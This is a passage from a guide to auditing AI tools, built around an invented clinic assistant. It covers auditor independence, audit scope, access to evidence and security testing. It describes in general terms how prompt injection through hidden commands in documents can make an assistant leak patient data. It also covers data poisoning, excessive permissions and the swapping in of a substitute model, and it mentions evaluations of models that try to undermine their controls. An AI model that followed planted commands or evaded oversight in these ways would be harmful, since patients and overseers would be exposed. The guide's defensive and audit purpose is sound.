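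AI developers and the organisations that test their models recruit from the same small group of specialists, so a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Sarbanes-Oxley covers the equivalent move in finance by generally barring an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year after someone from the audit team becomes the company's finance chief.

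Dependence on access is a bigger problem in AI than in accountancy. Testers of the most advanced models often have access only because the developer agrees, and it can refuse next time. Even the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel developers to give it access. Illinois gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. These restrictions are a sensible precaution against theft, but they leave the auditor with less evidence if the developer later disputes a finding.

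Industry can also influence the audit criteria, and if those are weak, even a wholly independent auditor will pass a weak tool. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Of the 143 members it identified, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. These shares don't measure how much each group influenced the text, and engineers from AI companies have knowledge that a standards committee needs. California's SB 813 requires such engineers in its working groups, alongside AI safety experts.

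### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

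The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Technical staff from outside institutions went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements (back-checks).
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

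Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had decided on a passing result before measuring. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

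Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's false readings didn't come mainly from incompetence or a few dishonest auditors.

The four parts were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than most of what an AI auditor looks at. A back-checker can measure the same chimney again and compare the readings, whereas two honest auditors could disagree about whether the clinic assistant's privacy notice is clear enough. The trial is strong evidence that the way auditors are selected and paid can corrupt an audit, but weaker evidence that the same package would work as well for AI.

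### Privacy seals and missing checks

TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal, which was harder to get, did not show the same pattern.

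A visitor who took the TRUSTe seal as a sign of a safer site would have been wrong on average. This could be true even if the seal made no site worse, because dubious sites have more to gain from looking respectable and so will be keener to buy a seal if its entry standard is low. Edelman's measure also covered more than TRUSTe had promised to check, since a site could follow its privacy policy and still send spam.

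In a 2014 case, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked certified companies every year, but had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each alleged missed check.

Some certifiers are barely real organisations. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026) summarises a case in which the victim was the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets. According to the charges, the chief executive of an IT company created an entity that purported to audit data centres. He then drafted letters in which it gave his own data centre the highest possible rating for reliability, availability and security, and he won a contract worth $10.7 million. Five years later, he had an employee send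 the SEC an updated letter from the same entity. Under a deferred prosecution agreement filed in January 2026, he must repay $1 million, pay a $500,000 penalty and do 150 hours of community service. A careful buyer would have looked up the certifier and asked who accredited it.

A larger and still disputed case concerns Delve, a start-up that promised to get companies through security and privacy compliance quickly. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, described anonymous reports by a writer who claimed to be a former Delve client. The writer alleged that Delve produced fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious certification businesses abroad. Delve's clients included firms that handle Americans' health data, as the clinic assistant does.

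Delve's founders denied the accusations in a video on 3 April 2026, calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, The Tech reported. But according to a summary of TechCrunch's coverage by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Delve dropped substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free re-audits and security tests. Its chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

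The fraud allegation rests largely on one anonymous source and remains unproven. But by Delve's own account, it prepared its clients' paperwork and also ran the network of auditors who judged it, which is enough to worry a buyer. An auditor in that position depends on the platform for many future clients, so it has more reason to please the platform than to please any single client. If the clinics receive a report produced this way, they can call the audit firm directly and ask what the firm itself tested.

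### Which remedies would have helped

Illinois and California both ban auditor fees that depend on the audit's result. These bans are useful, but they would have done little in Gujarat, where auditors could expect to lose future work if they reported the truth. A client who pays the same fee whatever the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Assigning auditors at random prevents companies from choosing a more lenient firm. Someone must have the authority to make the assignment, which is easy when a regulator requires the audit but hard in a voluntary market. Random assignment doesn't fix weak audit criteria or a company's control over the auditor's access.

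With **pooled funding**, companies pay into a fund that pays the auditors, so an auditor's fee is not tied to a particular client. The fee has to cover the cost of the work, which California's "reasonable market rates" may not do if lenient firms have already driven prices down. An auditor on a fixed fee can also do less work for the same money. A pool alone would not have prevented faults like TRUSTe's missed checks.

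Back-checks address that weakness. Suppose an auditor claims to have inspected 200 records of changes to the clinic assistant but invented a fifth of the results. A second firm that rechecks 15 of the records at random has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one invented result. If the auditor invented only one in 20, the chance drops to about 55%, so detecting less frequent cheating requires a larger sample. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of exposure from 2% to 20% would cut the loss needed to deter a false report from £10 million to £1 million.

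Back-checks of a language model need more care than back-checks of a chimney. If the assistant discloses another patient's data in an average of three conversations per 1,000, an honest auditor who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing no disclosures. If a second firm then finds three, that doesn't show that the auditor lied. The auditor should therefore keep the full transcripts, the exact instructions and the model version, so that the second firm can check whether the tests took place and whether the auditor judged the answers fairly.

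**Rotation** makes the auditee change auditors after a set period. EU law requires banks and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, with extensions in some countries. A new firm can look at the auditee afresh and has no long-standing relationship to protect. But if the auditee picks the replacement, it can pick a lenient one, and the new firm will want to keep the contract for as long as the rules allow. The Gujarat auditors reported differently under two systems at the same time, which suggests that how auditors are paid and selected matters more than how long they have known the auditee. Rotation also loses the previous auditor's knowledge, which is a real drawback when the AI tool is complicated.

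**Liability** lets people who relied on a bad audit sue the auditor. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) describes two recent successes against financial auditors. In March 2026 Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with shareholders of the energy company Scana over its audits for an abandoned nuclear project. Hedge fund investors also won about $9 million from BDO in arbitration. A judge upheld that award in January, and BDO is appealing. Such suits are usually hard to bring, and the Scana case took six years.

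Claims against an auditor would be even harder for patients than for investors. An investor can show a financial loss and may have read the accounts, while a patient whose diagnosis went to a stranger has suffered a harm that is hard to value in money and has probably never heard of the auditor. Liability works better for the clinics, which can write it into the contract.

An audit can affect the auditee's own liability. The final version of SB 813 drops the first draft's proposed legal defence, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. An audit done to a standard identified under the law is now relevant evidence in a case about harm, but it does not decide the case.

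### The clearinghouse proposal and the shortage of experts

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a US research and policy group, proposes combining several of these remedies. It calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for AI auditors, accredit them and oversee their work. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. The paper compares this system with crash tests for cars and with the audits of listed companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board.

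The proposal is closer to the Gujarat system than any of the three state laws is, because the auditee doesn't choose its auditor. The comparison with listed companies is less apt, since they still choose and pay their own auditors. The opt-in is a weakness because a company with something to hide can stay out unless customers or insurers insist that it join. According to the paper, recent Supreme Court decisions have also made federal agencies less independent of politics, and a federal clearinghouse would face the same pressure. An administration friendly to a particular developer could influence who gets accredited.

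Another objection is that there are too few auditors to assign. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) complains that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Latham & Watkins expects the law's requirements to shrink the field considerably at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence from the developers. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for, advised or taken money from a leading developer would rule out many of the people who know how the models fail. If only two or three firms remained, random assignment would also be fairly predictable.

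The scarcity of experts is a stronger objection to some independence rules than to others. A lifetime ban on former employees excludes many experts. A rule that the auditee may not choose the auditor or pay it directly excludes hardly any, because the same experts can do the same work when someone else selects and pays them. The Gujarat auditors, for example, became more truthful without being replaced. While experts are scarce, it makes sense to be strict about current business ties, payment and selection, and to handle older ties through disclosure, waiting periods and mixed teams in which nobody reviews a former employer alone.

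The clinics can find an auditor more easily than Illinois can, because many more firms can test a tool built on a language model and audit the company behind it than can judge whether a frontier model might help to build a weapon. The clinics could copy much of the Gujarat system in their contract. The provider would pay a fixed fee in advance into an account that the clinics control. The clinics would pick one firm at random from three that had passed the six checks, and would reserve part of the fee to pay another of the three to repeat a sample of the tests. The provider's other customers could join in and share one audit and its cost.

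## Setting the scope and getting access to evidence

Before any testing starts, the clinics, the provider and the auditor have to agree in writing on what the auditor will examine. Even an honest and skilled auditor will produce a useless report if this scope statement leaves out the tool's risky parts, or if the provider can withhold evidence about them.

### What a scope statement contains

1. **The object.** This can be a model, a finished tool or an organisation. Tests of the rented language model alone would reveal nothing about the clinic assistant's connection to patient records. An audit of the provider's management could find excellent procedures and miss an assistant that confuses patients.
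2. **The version.** The statement needs the software's release number and the model's exact version, because developers often keep a brand name while changing the model behind it.
3. **The configuration.** This means the standing instructions, filters, permissions and connected functions. The same model is far more dangerous once it can send messages.
4. **The uses covered.** These include who uses the tool, for what and in which languages.
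5. **The criteria.** Two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. "The assistant protects privacy" is too vague for that. "No reply discloses another patient's data in 30,000 test conversations" is precise enough.
6. **The period.** The auditor needs start and end dates for the records and separate dates for the tests.
7. **The exclusions.** Each one needs a reason, such as lack of money or a refusal of access.

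Two recent agreements with OpenAI show how much the coverage of an assessment can vary. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices, where staff from the testing organisation Transluce will review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls placed on them. A buyer could not learn from either project whether an OpenAI product leaks personal data.

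The Apollo project also shows how a scope can shrink after both sides have agreed to it. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work so far that it might not reach a firm finding. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI took the scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. The announcement had promised work across training, evaluations and internal use, but under "scoped rules of access", which allows either reading. The clinics can avoid such disputes by naming the systems, records and staff in scope.

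They should also let the auditor widen the scope. Brundage and colleagues point out that some important problems become visible only after the work has begun. The clinics could reserve part of the budget for this extra work.

### One date or several months

An audit can assess a company on a single date or over a period. SOC 2 reports, a common form of security report in the United States, come in both kinds. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company's safeguards were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

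Suppose the provider promises that two managers approve every change to the clinic assistant, but it skips the approval for four of the 40 changes it makes in six months. An auditor who visits for a day and picks one change has a 90% chance of picking an approved one, and a provider that knows the date can have a good example ready. An auditor who draws 20 of the 40 changes at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved change. An audit that covers a longer period is also more likely to include events that strain a company's procedures, such as a security incident, a rushed update or the departure of an employee whose passwords still work.

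A long audit period helps less with tests of behaviour than with reviews of records. An auditor working in June can read the approval records from January but often can't test the assistant as it was then, because the developer may have retired the model it used. A report that covers "January to June" may therefore rest on six months of records but only two weeks of testing.

Those two weeks may not be enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found that outside testers had about one week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers can find obvious faults but usually can't design new tests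 or repeat ones that went wrong.

### AI Assurance Levels

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers, called AI Assurance Levels or AALs, combine time, access and method:

| Level | Time | Main access | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on and off; some documents and interviews | The auditor found no glaring fault in one system | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may be hiding something | $300,000 to $600,000 |
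| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | In the areas sampled, the company did what its policies promise | Faults outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | Full model internals; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Serious safety gaps and large secret training runs are unlikely | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
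| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Auditors would catch even a determined cheat before serious harm | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that some other professions would not consider AAL-1 work an audit. Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A hurried reader could mistake this for a finding that the system can't help with them.

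Only part of the scheme applies to ordinary tools. Much of it concerns training runs and the computing power they use, and the clinic assistant's provider doesn't train models. Even the scheme's cheapest level might cost more than the clinics pay for the assistant.

A small software company is much easier to examine than a frontier developer. In a few weeks, an auditor could read every change to the assistant and interview everyone who can make one. The evidence about the provider's own work would resemble AAL-2, but the evidence about the rented model would fall short even of AAL-1, because the auditor couldn't switch off the developer's filters or compare different versions. A single level for the whole assistant would hide this difference, so the report should state the auditor's confidence in each part separately. It should also avoid the AAL labels, because they come from a proposal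 and no official body checks whether auditors use them correctly.

### What each kind of access reveals

Researchers call query-only access to a model "black-box", full access to its internals "white-box", and anything in between "grey-box". Company documents and logs also matter in an audit of a finished tool.

- **Queries only.** The auditor writes to the assistant as a patient would. This can reveal wrong answers, disclosures and some successful attacks, but rarely their cause. Charnock and colleagues note that no tester can cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that query-only methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A filter can also hide what the model would do if the filter failed.
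- **Documents and staff.** Contracts, past test results and interviews show who can change the assistant and which known faults nobody fixed. The standing instructions help the auditor tell whether the assistant declined a request because of a rule or because it couldn't do the task. Practice that differs from the documents stays hidden unless a member of staff admits to it.
- **Logs.** These show which records the assistant opened for real patients and which messages it sent. They can expose mistakes that no tester would have thought of. The auditor can't see events that the provider never logged or has already deleted, and someone may have edited the rest. One check is to compare the provider's logs with those of the clinics' own records system.
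- **Model internals.** If the auditor can see the probability that the model gives each possible next word, they can estimate its behaviour more precisely than by counting replies. Retraining a copy of the model can bring out abilities that it normally suppresses. None of this shows who approves changes or whether the connection to patient records is secure. It is also the riskiest access to grant, because a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's secret design from the probabilities.

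Logs and staff interviews are more useful than model internals for auditing the clinic assistant, because most of the likely failures come from how the provider connected the model to the clinics' systems.

Frontier developers have started to offer broader access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the research centre GovAI, argues that outside assessors need employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, because many risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such access the same month. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but judges that they fall short of Altman's promise.

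The audit report should list the access the auditor received. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, does this in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, and it received the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. It also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The clinics should include the same kind of list in their report but refuse any clause that requires the developer to approve the text.

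### Protecting trade secrets and patient data

Illinois law addresses both auditors' need for access and developers' need for secrecy. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the auditor's access includes unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave without copies. The auditor's working papers and unredacted reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests if the state agency or the attorney general receives them. Latham & Watkins advises developers to draft their security rules well before 2028 and put them in the auditor's contract.

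To make up for not having copies, the auditor can leave the documents in a sealed file on the premises and take away only a hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If the company later produces a different version of a document, its hash won't match the auditor's.

The Act's audit clause does not specify who decides which materials are "reasonably necessary" when the two sides disagree. A contract can name an independent mediator, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Charnock and colleagues add routine precautions from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and a record of every file opened.

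Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive marker text in their tests and check later whether a model has learned it. Secure enclaves could protect both sides' secrets, but as of January 2026 the trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had covered only small systems outside normal use.

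The clinic assistant's sensitive material is mostly about patients, and the auditor can run nearly all the tests on invented ones. For the logs, the auditor should pick conversation numbers at random before the provider masks the names and phone numbers, because a provider that chose the conversations could leave out embarrassing ones. The auditor then compares a few masked conversations with the originals on the provider's premises to check that the masking removed nothing relevant. In the United States, an auditor normally has to sign a HIPAA contract before seeing identifiable records.

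### When the model's maker refuses access

The clinics' contract binds the provider, which may be one of many thousands of customers of the model's developer. The developer will probably refuse to admit an auditor, and that refusal is no evidence that the provider is hiding anything. The auditor still has several options:

1. **Ask for something smaller.** The developer may refuse an inspection but supply its latest security report, its data retention rules and a list of its subcontractors.
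2. **Use other people's audits.** More of these may soon exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that large AI developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They might not publish the results, and an audit of model safety may not cover what happens to a clinic's data.
3. **Get a signed statement.** OpenAI once gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This is weak evidence, but a false statement can give the customer a legal claim.
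4. **Test from outside.** The auditor can send queries to the model through the provider's account.
5. **Reduce the need for trust.** The provider could remove names and phone numbers before it sends text to the developer. It could also switch to a model that anyone can download, run it on its own servers and open those servers to the auditor.

If an important question remains unanswered, the auditor has to reflect that in the conclusion. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is fair when a provider hides its own logs, but harsh when its supplier won't cooperate. In that case, the auditor should mark the claim "not verified" and let the clinics decide whether to accept the risk.

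### Checking that customers use the audited version

In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking based on users' votes, where it came second. The version Meta had released for download placed far lower when the ranking's operators added it.

The clinic assistant's provider could do something similar by giving the auditor a copy with stricter instructions, fewer functions or a more expensive model. The copy could also differ by accident, if engineers fix faults on the test server but not the live one. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mismatch configuration drift. They also warn about portfolio blindness, where an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and readers assume its other systems are as good.

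To check that the audited copy matches the live assistant, the auditor chooses a day without notice and watches an engineer copy the instructions, software and settings from the live servers. The auditor then compares their hashes with those of the audited copy. The auditor can also send the same 200 hostile messages to both versions. If about 4 (2%) succeed against the audited copy and about 20 (10%) against the live assistant, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

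The rented model is harder to verify. The provider's logs may record the model's version name, but the company that runs the model supplies that name. A dishonest company could answer some requests with a cheaper model under the same name. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the ordinary user interface, and that tests based on the model's replies alone are often easy to evade.

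Such tests are improving. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for models that anyone can download. The auditor runs a copy of the promised model and measures how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for harmless differences in settings, the auditor counts the replies that remain very improbable. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in fees. The researchers simulated services that answered a tenth of requests with a different model, using 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. In 13 of them, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time, and it wrongly flagged services that used the promised model at most 7% of the time. But the result could depend on who ran the substitute. Under ordinary user settings and with 400 requests, the method caught one older release of the promised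 model 93% of the time when an outside company ran it, and never when the model's developer did.

The clinics' auditor can't use this method if the developer keeps its model files secret, as most leading US developers do. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software test worked reliably against a determined cheat and that hardware attestation was the strongest option. With attestation, a protected part of the processor signs a statement of which program and model files it has loaded. Until the developer offers attestation, the auditor has to list the model's identity as taken on trust.

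### The clinic assistant's scope statement

A full statement for the invented assistant could read like this:

> The audit covers the finished assistant, including its connection to patient records, its message function and its logs, and the provider's procedures for changing it. The auditor tests release 4.2 of the provider's software with the model version dated 15 November 2026, using the live instructions, filters, permissions and functions for this clinic group. An annex lists their hashes. The audit covers written conversations with patients about appointments and bills, in English and Spanish, and the tests include strangers who pose as patients and documents that contain hidden commands. The auditor checks five criteria: (1) in 30,000 test conversations modelled on real ones, the assistant discloses no patient's information to anyone else; (2) in 15 working days of attacks, the auditor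 can't make the assistant open a record or send a message without authority; (3) two named managers approved every change before it went live; (4) the provider deletes the text of each conversation after 30 days, including the copies on its cloud company's servers; and (5) the assistant tells every patient at the start that it is a machine. The auditor examines records from 1 January to 30 June 2027, including change records for every release in that period, and runs the tests in May and June on dates it chooses without notice. It has access to the live assistant, with 500 invented patients added to the records system, and to the instructions, program code, change records, logs and supplier contracts, and it can interview any employee in private. The audit excludes the model developer's internal systems because the developer refused access, so the auditor relies on the developer's signed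 statement that it deletes patients' text within 30 days and does not train on it. The audit also excludes the rest of the clinics' records system, because another firm audits it.

A perfect result would still leave some doubt, because a rare fault can escape even 30,000 test conversations.

Now suppose the provider's lawyer asks for one more exclusion, for integrations with customers' systems. This would remove the connection to patient records and the message function from the audit, though it sounds routine because those systems belong to the clinics. The auditor would then test an assistant that couldn't open records or send messages. It would pass the first two criteria automatically, and the auditor could truthfully report 30,000 conversations with no disclosures.

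The clinics can catch an exclusion like this before they sign. For each harm they fear, such as a bill sent to the wrong patient or a hidden command in a document, they should ask which test would reveal it. They should reject the exclusion if it removes the only test that would reveal one of these harms.

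## Testing security

Once both sides have agreed the scope, the auditor looks for ways to misuse the clinic assistant. The auditor lists what needs protecting, works out who could attack it and how, checks the ordinary security controls, tests for weaknesses specific to AI tools, grades the findings and retests the fixes, in that order. Before testing starts, the auditor needs written permission from every company whose systems the tests will touch, including the cloud company and the model's developer, because attacking a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. The testers aim their attacks at the records of the 500 invented patients and stop if a real patient's record appears.

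### What needs protecting, and from whom

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires companies to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. For the clinic assistant, the inventory includes patient records, conversation logs, the standing instructions, the message function and the help pages the assistant consults about billing. It also includes the digital keys the assistant's software uses to log in to other systems. These keys are easy to overlook, and a thief who copied the one for the records system could read every patient's file without using the assistant.

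The auditor then works out who might want each asset and how they could reach it:

| Attacker | Route | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger | Poses as a patient in the chat | Sees someone else's bill or appointment |
| Sender of a document | Hides a command in a letter or invoice | The assistant sends patient data to the wrong person |
| Former employee | Uses an account that nobody closed | Copies the logs |
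| Criminal who has broken into a supplier | Changes a software component | Reads whatever that component handles |
| Competitor | Sends huge numbers of questions | Builds a copy of the assistant |

The hidden command deserves the most attention. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside world. If a tool has all three, an attacker can use a hidden command to make it send out the private data. The clinic assistant has all three, and removing any one would prevent this attack.

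### Ordinary controls

A thief with a working password doesn't need to trick a language model, so the auditor checks conventional security before anything else.

To check accounts, the auditor compares a list of everyone who has left the provider in the past six months with the accounts that still work. The auditor also searches the code for passwords and keys that engineers have left in it. To check encryption, the auditor captures test traffic between the four organisations to see whether it is readable, then checks who holds the keys to the stored logs and their backups.

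ETSI requires a risk assessment for every outside component, so the auditor picks several components and asks to see the assessments and their dates. To check patching, the auditor compares the installed software with published security fixes and counts the days the provider took to install each fix.

Two further tests take little time. The provider must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and the auditor can test this by sending in a harmless report and timing the reply. The auditor can also ask engineers to restore the last good version of the assistant while someone watches.

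### Weaknesses peculiar to AI tools

**Prompt injection.** A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. To test whether the assistant follows planted commands, the auditor puts harmless ones in messages and documents, such as an order to contact an invented patient. The auditor then checks the message logs and the records system, because the assistant can carry out a planted command and still give a normal reply.

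The usual defences against prompt injection are telling the model to ignore commands in documents, training it on past attacks, and scanning for suspicious text. All of them can fail. OWASP, a non-profit security community, therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker will get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

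**Data leakage through outputs.** The assistant might reveal another patient's details, its standing instructions or an access key that an engineer pasted into those instructions. The auditor gives each invented patient a unique marker, such as an unusual street name, and searches everything the assistant writes for markers that don't belong to the logged-in patient. Some of the invented patients should share a name, to test whether the assistant confuses them. The best defence is for the records system to release only the logged-in patient's file, so the model has no other patient's records to reveal. A filter on outgoing text can catch some of the remaining leaks. The privacy audit separately tests whether the model can reproduce its training data.

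**Excessive permissions.** OWASP calls this weakness excessive agency and traces it to too many functions, overly broad permissions or too much freedom to act without a person's approval. The auditor compares what the assistant's account may do with what booking and billing require. The auditor then bypasses the language model and calls each function directly with another patient's number to see whether the software refuses. The defence is to remove unnecessary functions, limit what the rest can do and require a person's approval for unusual actions.

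An attacker can poison an AI tool's data by planting false or malicious material in the model's training data or in documents that the tool consults. ETSI warns that developers usually discover poisoned training data after training, if they discover it at all. The auditor traces a sample of the data to its sources, checks who can change it, and puts a harmless false statement into a test copy of the help pages to see whether the provider detects it. The clinics' auditor can test the help pages this way but cannot inspect the rented model's training data. Defences include recording where data came from, requiring approval for changes and comparing file hashes.

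**Model theft.** A thief can copy a model's files, or can imitate the model by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. The defences are strict controls on access to the files and quotas on questions. The auditor checks who can download the files, then sends questions rapidly from one account and from several to see whether limits and alarms work. The clinic assistant's provider has no model files, so its auditor can keep this test short.

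### Which published criteria an auditor can use

OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The third version, released in August 2026, ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, up from sixth. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the rest, which include supply chain risks, poisoning and misinformation.

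The founder of OWASP's top-ten list says contributors tested their expert judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, or they may be rare. The evidence for excessive agency is firmer because expert opinion and the incident record agree.

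The list helps an auditor find gaps in a test plan, but no tool can pass or fail it. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* is better suited to an audit because its requirements are testable. The stable version, 1.0, has 191 of them in 12 chapters. One is to verify that an agent's login credentials change on a set schedule. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 2 is for systems such as those that process personal data, and level 3 is for regulated industries and other high-value targets. The clinic assistant fits both descriptions, so the contract has to name a level. A sensible choice would be level 2 throughout, with level 3 for access control and agents. Volunteers are already working on version 1.01, and requirement numbers can change, so the report should cite the version.

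The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, has been in force since December 2025 and covers more of the provider's organisation, from staff training to the disposal of old data. Its 13 principles are broad. For example, developers must design systems to withstand attacks on the AI, but the standard doesn't set an attack success rate above which a system fails. It also recommends independent security testers ("should") but doesn't require them ("shall"), so a company could claim to follow the mandatory provisions after testing only with its own staff. In January 2026, a companion document on assessing conformity was still in development, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without such a document, two auditors could test the same provision differently.

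The US standards agency, NIST, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Each adaptation, or overlay, selects and adjusts controls for one type of system, and using it is optional. The planned overlays include one for assistants built on language models and another for single AI agents. At the start of December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, so it doesn't fit the clinic assistant.

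In October 2026, NIST changed "AI Systems" in the project's name to "Super Intelligence Systems", after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". A provider may claim to meet NIST's overlay for AI assistants under either name, but NIST hasn't finished that overlay.

NIST has also drafted a common vocabulary for attacks on AI, with a focus on agents (Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The draft is open for comment until 18 December. An auditor can use its terms to describe a finding but not to decide whether a tool passes.

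For the clinic assistant, the verification standard works best as the technical checklist and the ETSI standard as the checklist for the provider's procedures. Neither includes a scale for rating the severity of findings, so the auditor has to agree on one with the clinics in advance.

### What a clean test result supports

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If an auditor has seen *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

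(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 tries, if the true rate equals the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
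| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

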